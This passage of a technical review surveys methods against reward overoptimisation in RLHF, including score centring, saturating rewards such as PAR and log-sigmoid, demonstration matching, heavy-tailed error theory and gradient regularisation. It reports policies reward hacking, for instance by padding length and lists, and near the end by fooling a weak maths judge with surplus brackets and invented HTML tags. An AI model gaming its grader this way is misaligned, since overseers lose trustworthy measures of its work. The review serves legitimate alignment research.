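Limiting score gaps did not reliably help. On the hardest test, the hinge loss did better than the ordinary loss for both Llama models but worse for both Qwen models. The norm-normalised loss did worse than the ordinary loss throughout, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence that hidden-state length carries useful information. Another possible reason is that the norm-normalised loss does not distinguish between preferences above 80%.

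### The policy-training experiment

Hong and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policies against two of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, one trained with the ordinary loss and one with BSR. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method that draws several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average score of the others.

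Each policy's own proxy score kept rising. The gold reward stalled in the second half of training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under BSR. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to see without label noise, so the clean labels may explain why the gold reward stalled rather than clearly fell.

To produce the difference, BSR must have changed the gaps between scores as well as moving their average to zero. The researchers drew two responses per prompt, and the algorithm computes the advantage of each as its own score minus the other's. Any offset for the prompt cancels, so moving the average alone would have left the policy updates unchanged.

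It is less clear whether BSR changed the relative sizes of the scores or only their overall scale. Leave-one-out advantages are not divided by their standard deviation, so smaller scores push the policy less. Both runs used β = 0.05, and Hong and colleagues report no adjustment for score scale, so smaller scores under BSR would have acted like a higher β. The training curves also fit this possibility. With the ordinary reward model, the KL divergence jumped early in training before the proxy score rose much, while with BSR the two rose together more steadily.

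The researchers plot proxy scores against KL divergence but describe the stall in gold reward in terms of training time, so the experiment does not compare gold reward at matched divergence. Training against the ordinary reward model at several values of β would show whether a higher β removes the stall. They did not train policies against the hinge, norm-normalised or gap-widening reward models, so these models' effect on exploitability is untested here.

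### Harder comparisons and shorter answers

In their last experiments, Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on Skywork's preference data and tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses written in plainer or more elaborate styles. In the easy comparisons the correct response is more elaborate, and in the hard ones the incorrect response is.

| Weight on the BSR penalty | Hard (%) | Normal (%) | Easy (%) | Overall (%) |
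|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on hard comparisons and fell by 6.5 on easy ones, leaving the overall score flat. Hong and colleagues interpret the gain as better detection of subtle differences. A weaker preference for elaborate style fits the results better, since it would raise accuracy on hard comparisons and lower it on easy ones. In a simple model where the score gap is the sum of a quality effect, a style effect and normally distributed noise, the accuracies in the table imply that, relative to the noise, the style effect shrank by about 38% and the quality effect by about 7%.

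A weaker preference for headings and detail could still make the reward model more useful, because a policy can easily add both and the weaker preference leaves it less to exploit. The researchers also cite the benchmark's finding that hard accuracy correlates best with the quality of trained policies, while easy accuracy has almost no correlation.

The baseline in the top row is Skywork's published reward model, which Hong and colleagues did not train, so it may differ from their models in more than the penalty. However, it scores almost the same as their model with a penalty weight of 0.0001, and the trend continues across the three models they trained. The baseline alone is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between easy and hard comparisons.

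The reward model with a weight of 0.001 was chosen for another round of policy training, again with β = 0.05. The resulting policy was evaluated with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare its answers with a baseline system's and adjusts the win rate for length.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2.59 | 2,247 |
| RLOO with the ordinary reward model | 8.41 | 2,180 |
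| RLOO with the BSR reward model | 9.02 | 1,337 |

The 7% increase in win rate reported in the paper's abstract is relative. The absolute difference is 0.61 percentage points, or about five answers on the benchmark's 805 prompts, which is too small to establish that either policy is better.

The change in length is much larger and is hard to explain by a difference in scale alone. Smaller scores would have kept the policy closer to its starting point, where answers averaged 2,247 characters. But the BSR policy's answers became 40% shorter, while the ordinary policy's barely changed in length. The two reward models must therefore favour different responses, which agrees with the shift on RM-Bench. Shorter answers of similar judged quality are a benefit, though two endpoints cannot show how either policy would perform under heavier optimisation.

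### Other evidence on centring

*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models that judge responses about images as well as text, tested per-pair centring by varying the weight on the squared sum of the two scores from 0 to 0.1. Its final recipe omits this penalty, so the test gives little reason to expect a general benefit from per-pair centring. This doesn't directly contradict the BSR results, because the penalty, the data and the type of model all differ.

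Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies roughly to convergence at several KL coefficients and plotted gold reward against KL divergence, which avoids comparing reward models at a single β. Their reward models for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts were all centred, yet policies trained against a single model still overoptimised it. In many runs, the score from a larger reward model fell even as the policy improved on its own training objective.

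The policies exploited features that all the reward models favoured. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dialogue data, but in roughly half of the answers from most of the trained dialogue policies. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Centring each training pair does not remove such preferences, because a reward model can score the longer summary 1 and the shorter one −1 just as easily as 11 and 9. Centring therefore did not prevent the damage, though it may have reduced it, since Eisenstein and colleagues had no uncentred reward models for comparison.

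## Saturating the reward during policy training

A developer can leave the reward model unchanged and flatten its high scores before using them to train the policy, instead of constraining scores while the reward model trains. The reward then saturates, meaning that above some level a higher score adds little or nothing to it.

### What flattening the top changes

A saturating transformation shrinks reward gaps near the top of the scale more than gaps lower down, whereas rescaling changes every gap by the same factor. Saturation therefore reduces the extra reward for an extremely high-scoring response over a good one, relative to the extra reward for a good response over an ordinary one.

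In the three-response example, the reference policy's probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2, and the gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2. Capping the proxy scores at 1 lowers the third score from 2 to 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's probabilities are then 0.549, 0.406 and 0.045. The expected gold reward is 0.406 − 2 × 0.045 = 0.316, compared with −0.202 without the cap.

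Part of this improvement comes from the policy moving less, since the KL divergence is 0.41 with the cap and 0.92 without it. At a divergence of 0.41, the policy trained on uncapped scores has a gold reward of about zero. So about 0.20 of the total difference of 0.52 comes from moving less, and about 0.32 comes from the change in relative gaps.

The cap helps here because the top score was wrong. If the third response really is the best, with a gold reward of 2, the policy can't learn that from the capped reward. The table compares both cases at a divergence of 0.41. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid rows apply σ(r) and log σ(r) to the scores, and the last row rewards closeness to a score of 1.

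| Reward | Values for the three responses | Gold reward if the third is bad (−2) | Gold reward if the third is good (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0, 1, 2 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.69, −0.31, −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Cap at 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Minus squared distance from 1 | −1, 0, −1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

At this divergence, the cap lowers gold reward by 0.05 if the top-scoring response is good and raises it by 0.32 if it isn't. A developer who doesn't know which case applies does better with the cap unless the chance that the response is good exceeds about 87%. When the response is good, the loss from the cap grows with optimisation. As β approaches zero, gold reward approaches 1.1 with the cap and 2 without it.

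The sigmoid and log-sigmoid never make different scores equal, so they only delay the fall in gold reward. Gold reward peaks at 0.12 with the sigmoid and 0.16 with the log-sigmoid, compared with 0.09 for the raw scores, but in all three cases it falls towards −2 as β approaches zero. The cap gives the same curve as isotonic regression did, so gold reward keeps rising towards 0.7.

The two smooth transformations do not change which sample best-of-n selects, but the cap can, because it creates ties. If ties are broken at random, the expected gold reward at n = 40 is 0.69 with the cap, whereas with raw scores it has just turned negative.

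A single cap for all prompts is hard to place, because score offsets can differ between prompts. In the example, any cap above 0 and up to 1 gives the same curve, but a cap of 0 gives all the responses the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. The smooth methods deal with the offsets by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

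Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive their transformation from a definition of the policy they want. They call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response, and they want the policy to sample from the starting model's responses on condition that they are good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · P(good). The KL-regularised optimum for a reward u is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β), so at β = 1 the two match if u is log P(good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is

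u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference response's score. Other values of β raise P(good) to the power 1/β.

In the paper's example, two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10 when trained on raw scores, but by only 1.01 when trained on the transformed reward. The smaller shift is safer because the reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart reliably.

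The reference determines where the reward starts to flatten. Far below the reference, each extra point of score adds nearly a full point of reward. At the reference it adds half a point, and three points above the reference it adds only 0.05. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

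They trained policies with PPO at many KL coefficients, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They then evaluated the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a prompted language model, PaLM 2. On both evaluations, the transformed reward gave better policies at every level of KL divergence, which a change of scale alone can't explain. The larger reward model may share the smaller one's biases, but PaLM 2 did not learn from that preference data in the same way.

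At roughly equal divergence, policies trained with the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores. They also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

Neither half of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction made the results worse.

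The transformation can also help best-of-n when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose one response beats its reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, while another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Each response's raw scores, measured from the references, add up to 4.39. The transformed scores add up to the log of the product of the probabilities. That product is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the first wins. The sum is the log probability that a response is good on both counts, assuming the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response. In tests with up to 191 samples, the sum of transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw ones. The gain comes from a change in ranking, so it isn't evidence that flattening a single reward helps best-of-n.

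### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), scores M responses from the starting model and gives the policy's response the reward

(1/M) Σ σ(r − r_ref,m),

the average predicted probability that it beats each of them. A response that scores 3 against references of 1, 2 and 4 has probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, so its reward is 0.63. With a single reward model, averaging over references still gives a strictly increasing function of r, so it has no effect on best-of-n.

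PAR and the log-sigmoid differ most on bad responses. Moving a response from six points below the reference to three points below raises the log-sigmoid reward by 2.95 but the PAR reward by only 0.04. Moving one from the reference score to three points above it raises the log-sigmoid reward by 0.64 and the PAR reward by 0.45. PAR therefore rewards the policy very little for improving its worst answers, while the log-sigmoid has no lower bound and can produce very large negative rewards.

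In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policies on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.005 and ten references per prompt. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. After one epoch, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Reward | Transformation | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
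|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Standardised | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 |
| Clipped | Keeps scores within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Min-max | Maps the running minimum to 0 and the running maximum to 1 | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref), with the 85th percentile as reference | 47.6 | 1,556 |
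| PAR | Average of σ(r − r_ref) over ten references | 70.8 | 1,207 |

The starting model would score 50% against itself, with an average length of 899. Three methods change the reward model instead. Averaging the weights of five reward models reached 60.7%, while separating length from quality and adding a squared penalty during reward-model training each scored zero.

A win rate near zero means the policy broke down completely. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on raw scores wrote of "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". A coefficient of 0.005 was evidently too low for the raw scores. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, and so did capping the score at a fixed value.

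The min-max result suggests that score scale explains much of the difference. At any moment, min-max is a linear rescaling with no flattening at the top, yet it came within four points of PAR. Standardising is also linear, but it leaves scores with a standard deviation of about 1, whereas min-max compresses the whole range into one unit, which acts like a higher β. Scale also affects the log-sigmoid result. The log-sigmoid's slope is twice PAR's near the reference and more than twice below it, so a coefficient of 0.005 restrained that policy less. This may be why the policy did worse than its starting model here, while log-sigmoid did well in Wang and colleagues' sweep over coefficients.

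Clipping probably failed because its permitted range follows the running mean of the policy's scores, so the ceiling rises as the scores rise. PAR's references come from the frozen starting model, so its reward can never exceed 1, however high the policy's scores get.

The differences between the methods became clearer in a second epoch of training, when the win rates of min-max and the averaged reward model declined while PAR's stayed high and fairly stable. PAR worked about as well with one reference per prompt as with ten. A sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which rises late and then flattens abruptly, led to low win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

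One reason to flatten high scores is that they are less well calibrated. The reward model's predicted preference for the policy's response over the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 but became less reliable above that. Under PAR, a response at 0.8 can gain at most another 0.2, however high its raw score goes. But this cap does not guarantee that the policy stays near its starting point. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the optimal policy can have a KL divergence of up to 1/0.005 = 200 nats, compared with about 10 nats for Gao and colleagues' best-of-60,000.

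Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable, which makes the policy updates erratic. Their theorem bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later rewards. At their γ of 0.999 that bound is a million, which is much looser than it needs to be. PAR gives one reward per response, between 0 and 1, so the variance can't exceed 0.25 if the KL penalty is excluded.

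Further runs on the HH-RLHF dialogue data fit the critic explanation. Under PPO, the Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) policies showed reward hacking when trained on raw scores, and the two larger ones then collapsed. PAR kept all three stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. Under GRPO, which has no critic, PAR made less difference. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and ended near 0.62 with PAR. Qwen finished at 0.84 with raw scores and 0.81 with PAR.

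Two of the researchers checked 200 of the automatic judgements of PAR policies and found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. The larger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly lengthens the period in which a developer can stop training without losing quality.

### Flattening under group normalisation

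GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation undoes part of the flattening. If three responses score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference, their PAR rewards are 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. After the division, their advantages are −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw scores. The overall spread is the same as for the raw scores, and only the relative sizes of the gaps differ.

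In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this amplification of tiny gaps causes reward hacking in image generation, such as a drift towards unnaturally dark pictures. They replace each image's score with its win rate against the other images in its group. This resembles PAR, but with a hard threshold instead of the sigmoid and with references drawn from the current policy. The policy trained on win rates scored 69.5 on a test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 63.6 for the best policy trained on ordinary scores.

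The win rates come from a different, pairwise reward model, so better judgements could explain the gain. Win rates also don't protect against tiny gaps, because a consistent bias that decides every comparison counts as much as a real difference in quality. Win rates do limit outliers. In a group of eight with a consistent ranking and no ties, the top image's advantage is always 1.53, whereas with raw scores an extreme image's advantage could reach 2.65.

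### Aiming at a demonstration's score

All the rewards so far rise or stay level as the score rises. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, instead penalise scores that are too high. For each prompt, they take a human-written demonstration y_d and give the policy's response y the reward

−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))².

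In the three-response example, a demonstration that scores 1 makes the second response the best. With enough optimisation, the gold reward approaches 1 whether the third response is good or bad. This also changes the order of the responses, so it would affect best-of-n too.

The researchers tested the method with 7-billion-parameter Llama policies. When they trained a policy to write positive film reviews, maximising the raw classifier score gave almost perfect scores, but a judge model rated the text close to zero for naturalness. Matching the demonstrations' scores instead gave about the same naturalness as ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, with more success at the task. A well-chosen KL penalty also worked, but finding it took an extensive search.

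There was little overoptimisation on summaries of Reddit posts. The policy trained on raw scores without a KL penalty reached an average score of 5.64, compared with 4.14 for the demonstrations, and the judge rated its summaries 0.98 for naturalness. The demonstration-matched policy averaged 4.17 and was rated 0.97. The judge gave the human demonstrations only 0.80, so its ratings are a doubtful measure of human-like writing.

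Matching a single score also leaves other properties, such as length, unconstrained. The demonstration-matched summaries averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the demonstrations. When Rita and colleagues added a second target for length, the average fell to 39 tokens with no loss in judged quality. A conventional length penalty did equally well on their overall measure of similarity to the demonstrations, but they had to tune its weight. The main advantage of matching demonstrations is therefore predictability. However, the method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it discourages the policy from scoring higher than those demonstrations even where the reward model is right.

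*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a similar idea, with a bonus for responses whose likelihood falls within a set range. Removing the upper limit lowered response quality from 4.01 to 3.51, and removing the lower limit instead lowered it to 2.16. With both limits, the policy satisfied 28.8% of the constraints in its instructions, up from 22.2% before training but well short of the 41.4% it reached without the bonus. The policy achieved some of that higher figure by sacrificing quality, which was again only 2.16.

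### Heavy-tailed errors

The theoretical case for flattening is strongest when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* writes the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. A distribution has a heavy right tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the reference policy's proxy scores have such a tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy at the same time. If V has light tails, a policy with almost no divergence has almost the same true reward as the reference policy, so nearly all the gain comes from error.

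The proof constructs a policy that produces extreme scores, but rarely. Suppose scores above t have probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A policy that produces a score above 1,000 one time in a hundred gains at least about 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that produces a score above a million one time in 100,000 gains as much at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

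Bounding the reward closes this loophole. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy at KL divergence d can raise its average reward by at most √(d/2), so 0.0003 nats can add at most about 0.012. The bound must apply to each response, as it does in PAR. Applying a sigmoid to the policy's average score would not help, because a few enormous scores could still bring the transformed average close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence.

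However, bounding the reward doesn't correct the ranking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also analyses selecting responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected responses' average true reward returns to the average without selection as the threshold rises, because almost all of them exceed the threshold through error. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to both the score and the threshold leaves the same responses selected, so it can't prevent this.

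Light tails help only under further conditions. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result can fail without independence. In one counterexample, V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every value of V, yet the responses with the highest proxy scores are mostly mediocre ones with large errors, and their average true reward approaches zero.

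The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 Llama 7B-chat responses looked approximately normal. On 30,000 random token strings, the smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token strings that Starling scores highly. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, so a KL penalty would easily deter this.

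These tests measured the whole score U, not the error X, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Still, the results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual cause of overoptimisation. The paper attributes the falls in gold reward reported by Gao and colleagues to dependence between error and true reward. Bounding the scores does not remove this dependence.

A developer can change the penalty instead of the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. With a Rényi divergence of order 2, the optimal policy weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold t, rather than exponentially. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 would produce the same policy from the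 reward log(r − t), so the new penalty has the same effect as flattening high scores.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this limits how far the average proxy score can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, and that best-of-n has a similar limit. The limit applies to the proxy score, so it is compatible with the selection result above, in which the true reward gains nothing. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

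Bounding the reward can also introduce an error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a share-trading agent, whose profits depend heavily on rare large gains and losses. If a developer clips its reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

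## Whether flatter rewards are safer or only slower

Saturated rewards, smoothed labels and capped scores all leave a policy less to gain from extreme responses. This may protect the policy from a reward model's errors, or it may only slow training, so the policy exploits the same errors later. Evidence supports both views, partly because researchers use "flat" to mean several different things.

### Three meanings of flat

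- **Small score gaps.** The reward model gives similar scores to different responses. This depends only on the reward model and the responses compared.
- **Low reward variance.** The responses that a particular policy tends to produce have similar scores. This depends on the reward model and the policy.
- **A flat objective.** Small changes to the policy's parameters barely change its expected score. This also depends on how the parameters affect the responses.

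For one prompt, the reward variance is

Var[r] = E[(r(y) − E[r])²] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. It is half the average squared score gap, so multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c².

Reward variance can be low even when the gaps between scores are large. If one in 10,000 of a policy's responses scores 10 and the rest score 0, the variance is only 0.01. If the policy produces the high-scoring response half the time, the variance under the same reward model is 25.

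The objective can also be flat when the score variance is not low. At the optimum with a KL penalty, the score minus the penalty is the same for every response, so the gradient is zero. In the three-response example with β = 1, the score variance is 0.34 at that optimum, up from 0.12 under the reference policy.

### Why low variance slows learning

The link between variance and speed is easiest to see in a policy with a separate adjustable parameter (a logit) for each response. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for response y is π(y)(r(y) − E[r]). The squared length of the whole gradient is

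Σ π(y)² (r(y) − E[r])²,

which cannot exceed the variance, because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). The gradient is therefore never longer than the standard deviation of the scores.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a similar bound for language models, with a KL penalty included:

gradient length ≤ 6 M^(1/3) · L · J · V^(1/3).

Here V is the variance of the score minus the penalty, M is an upper limit on the size of that difference, L is the response length in tokens, and J measures how strongly the parameters affect the next-token logits. The proof splits responses into those whose reward lies within a distance c of the mean and those further away. The near ones add at most 2LJc to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the far ones have a total probability of at most V/c², so they add at most 4MLJV/c². Setting c = (MV)^(1/3) gives the bound.

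A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, but the paper shows that low variance prevents this too. Its main theorem concerns t_γ, the time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by γ:

t_γ ≥ C · V₀^(−1/3),

where V₀ is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, and C depends on γ, the KL coefficient, L and J. Cutting the initial variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

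The theorem holds for any bounded reward, whether or not the policy trains on it, so it limits how fast the gold reward can rise. Applied to the negative of the gold reward, it also limits how fast the gold reward can fall below its starting value. Low variance therefore delays harm as well as improvement.

Time here means the time taken by idealised gradient ascent, with exact gradients and tiny steps. A higher learning rate shortens it, and the Adam optimiser cancels much of the effect of a uniform change in reward scale.

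### Accurate but slow

The paper also proves that accuracy does not guarantee fast learning. For any starting policy with separate logits, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward by a given amount. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but with which training raises the gold reward quickly.

The slow model in the proof ranks every response correctly, but its scores all fall within a tiny range. The fast one gives a score of 1 to a single good response and scores close to 0 to all the others, mostly in the wrong order. Multiplying the slow model's scores by a large number could remove the slowness, so this version of the result is mainly about scale. The problem is harder to fix when only the probable responses have similar scores, because multiplying also enlarges the gaps between rare ones.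 Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, since a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. Suppose two reward models each give 1 to a different good response and −1 to everything else. If the policy produces the favoured response with probability p, the variance of the reward is 4p(1 − p), which is 0.36 at p = 10% and 0.0004 at p = 0.01%. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time therefore learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. If those probabilities are swapped, the policy learns faster from the second reward model.

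### Testing reward variance

The researchers tested these results on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback. For a sixth reward, they divided ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt correct.

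| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

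The policy was trained with RLOO for six epochs, in three separate runs per reward. Training on the shrunken reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

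Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM, initial variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in gold reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with that rise, and the average of variance and overall accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations rest on only six rewards, one of which was built to be accurate and slow. The researchers note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement.

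The variance in the table also depends on how they normalised the scores. They divided each reward by its standard deviation over all prompts together, so the variance is roughly the share of score variation that lies within prompts. Large offsets between prompts therefore lower a reward's figure and shrink its gaps within each prompt, although the offsets have no effect on what the policy should learn.

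In another test on a 1-billion-parameter policy, they instead divided the rewards by the square root of the average within-prompt variance. Every reward then starts with the same average variance, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one to be faster than another. The rewards that had ranked high on the original measure still did better. Something besides overall scale must contribute, such as how the variance is spread across prompts. For example, the policy still learns almost nothing from the shrunken reward on half of the prompts.

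Comparing the policies by KL divergence instead of epochs favours the more accurate reward models, because policies trained with them typically needed less divergence to reach a given gold reward. A high-variance proxy can therefore be better for a short run and still be more exploitable.

The researchers also tried four public reward models on several starting policies, and which model worked best depended on the policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it increased the reward it assigned by the largest amount, but did not produce the highest gold reward because the model was inaccurate.

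Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not reliably fix low variance. When the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise dominates its estimate, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too. In preliminary experiments, this scaling did not change the trends. The researchers suggest training reward models with a larger margin instead, but did not test this.

### The case that flatness protects

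Ackermann and colleagues argue that a flat objective is a sign that the reward model is accurate. Ideally, they would maximise the expected score minus the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current responses. Measuring that loss would require new comparisons throughout training, so they penalise the gradient instead and maximise

J − γ ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the policy's expected score and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is called gradient regularisation. The argument for it has three steps:

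1. Penalising the gradient steers training towards flat maxima, where a small change to the parameters does not lower the expected score by much.
2. At a flat maximum, a small change to a response also has little effect on its score. The policy therefore rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores.
3. If true quality changes smoothly, similar responses have similar quality. A large score gap between them must then be an error, which adds to the reward model's loss.

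For the last step, suppose that similar responses differ in true reward by at most D, and that a share P of the policy's response pairs are similar but have a score gap above K, with K larger than D. The reward model's loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P.

With K = 3, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022.

Removing such pairs removes only one kind of error. A reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly flat but useless. A policy can also make the objective flat by settling on a single response. In the three-response example, the reward variance and the gradient both vanish as β approaches zero, even though the policy has settled on the worst response.

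The derivation avoids this case by assuming a policy that draws continuous actions from a normal distribution of fixed width, so the policy can never settle on one action the way a language model can. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their theory and language models, and warn that the method could favour flat but wrong maxima.

### The algorithm and its results

Each update needs two gradients of the training loss:

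1. Generate and score responses, and compute the gradient g₁.
2. Move the parameters a small distance along g₁, with a multiplier ε of 0.001, and compute a second gradient g₂ on the same responses.
3. Restore the original parameters and update them using g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference between the gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing. Computing the second gradient takes little time compared with generating responses. In one experiment, it raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generation took 7.4 seconds.

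Score scale affects this penalty in the opposite way to a KL penalty. Doubling the scores doubles J but quadruples ‖∇J‖², which has the same effect as doubling γ, at least before gradient clipping. Testing at one fixed γ is therefore no fairer than testing at one fixed β.

In the main comparison with a KL penalty, Qwen 2.5 policies followed instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the training comparisons and judged the policies' answers against reference answers. The researchers tuned each method's strength and stopped each run early, based on its win rate.

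| Method | 0.5 billion parameters (%) | 1.5 billion (%) | 3 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Early stopping means the methods are compared at good checkpoints, so a method gains little by only delaying overoptimisation. The largest advantage over the KL penalty, 6.4 points, comes from the 3-billion-parameter model, for which the researchers tried only two KL coefficients and one value of γ. At 1.5 billion parameters, they repeated the whole process with three starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but reference resets did best with the most accurate reward model.

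Gradient regularisation also helped against a weak judge. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on grade-school maths, and a language model of the same size graded its answers. Without a penalty, the policy's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It ended at 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation, although the researchers had not tuned either penalty for this task. In a similar run with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and no penalty, the gradient grew as reward hacking began, and the policy misled the judge by adding surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags.

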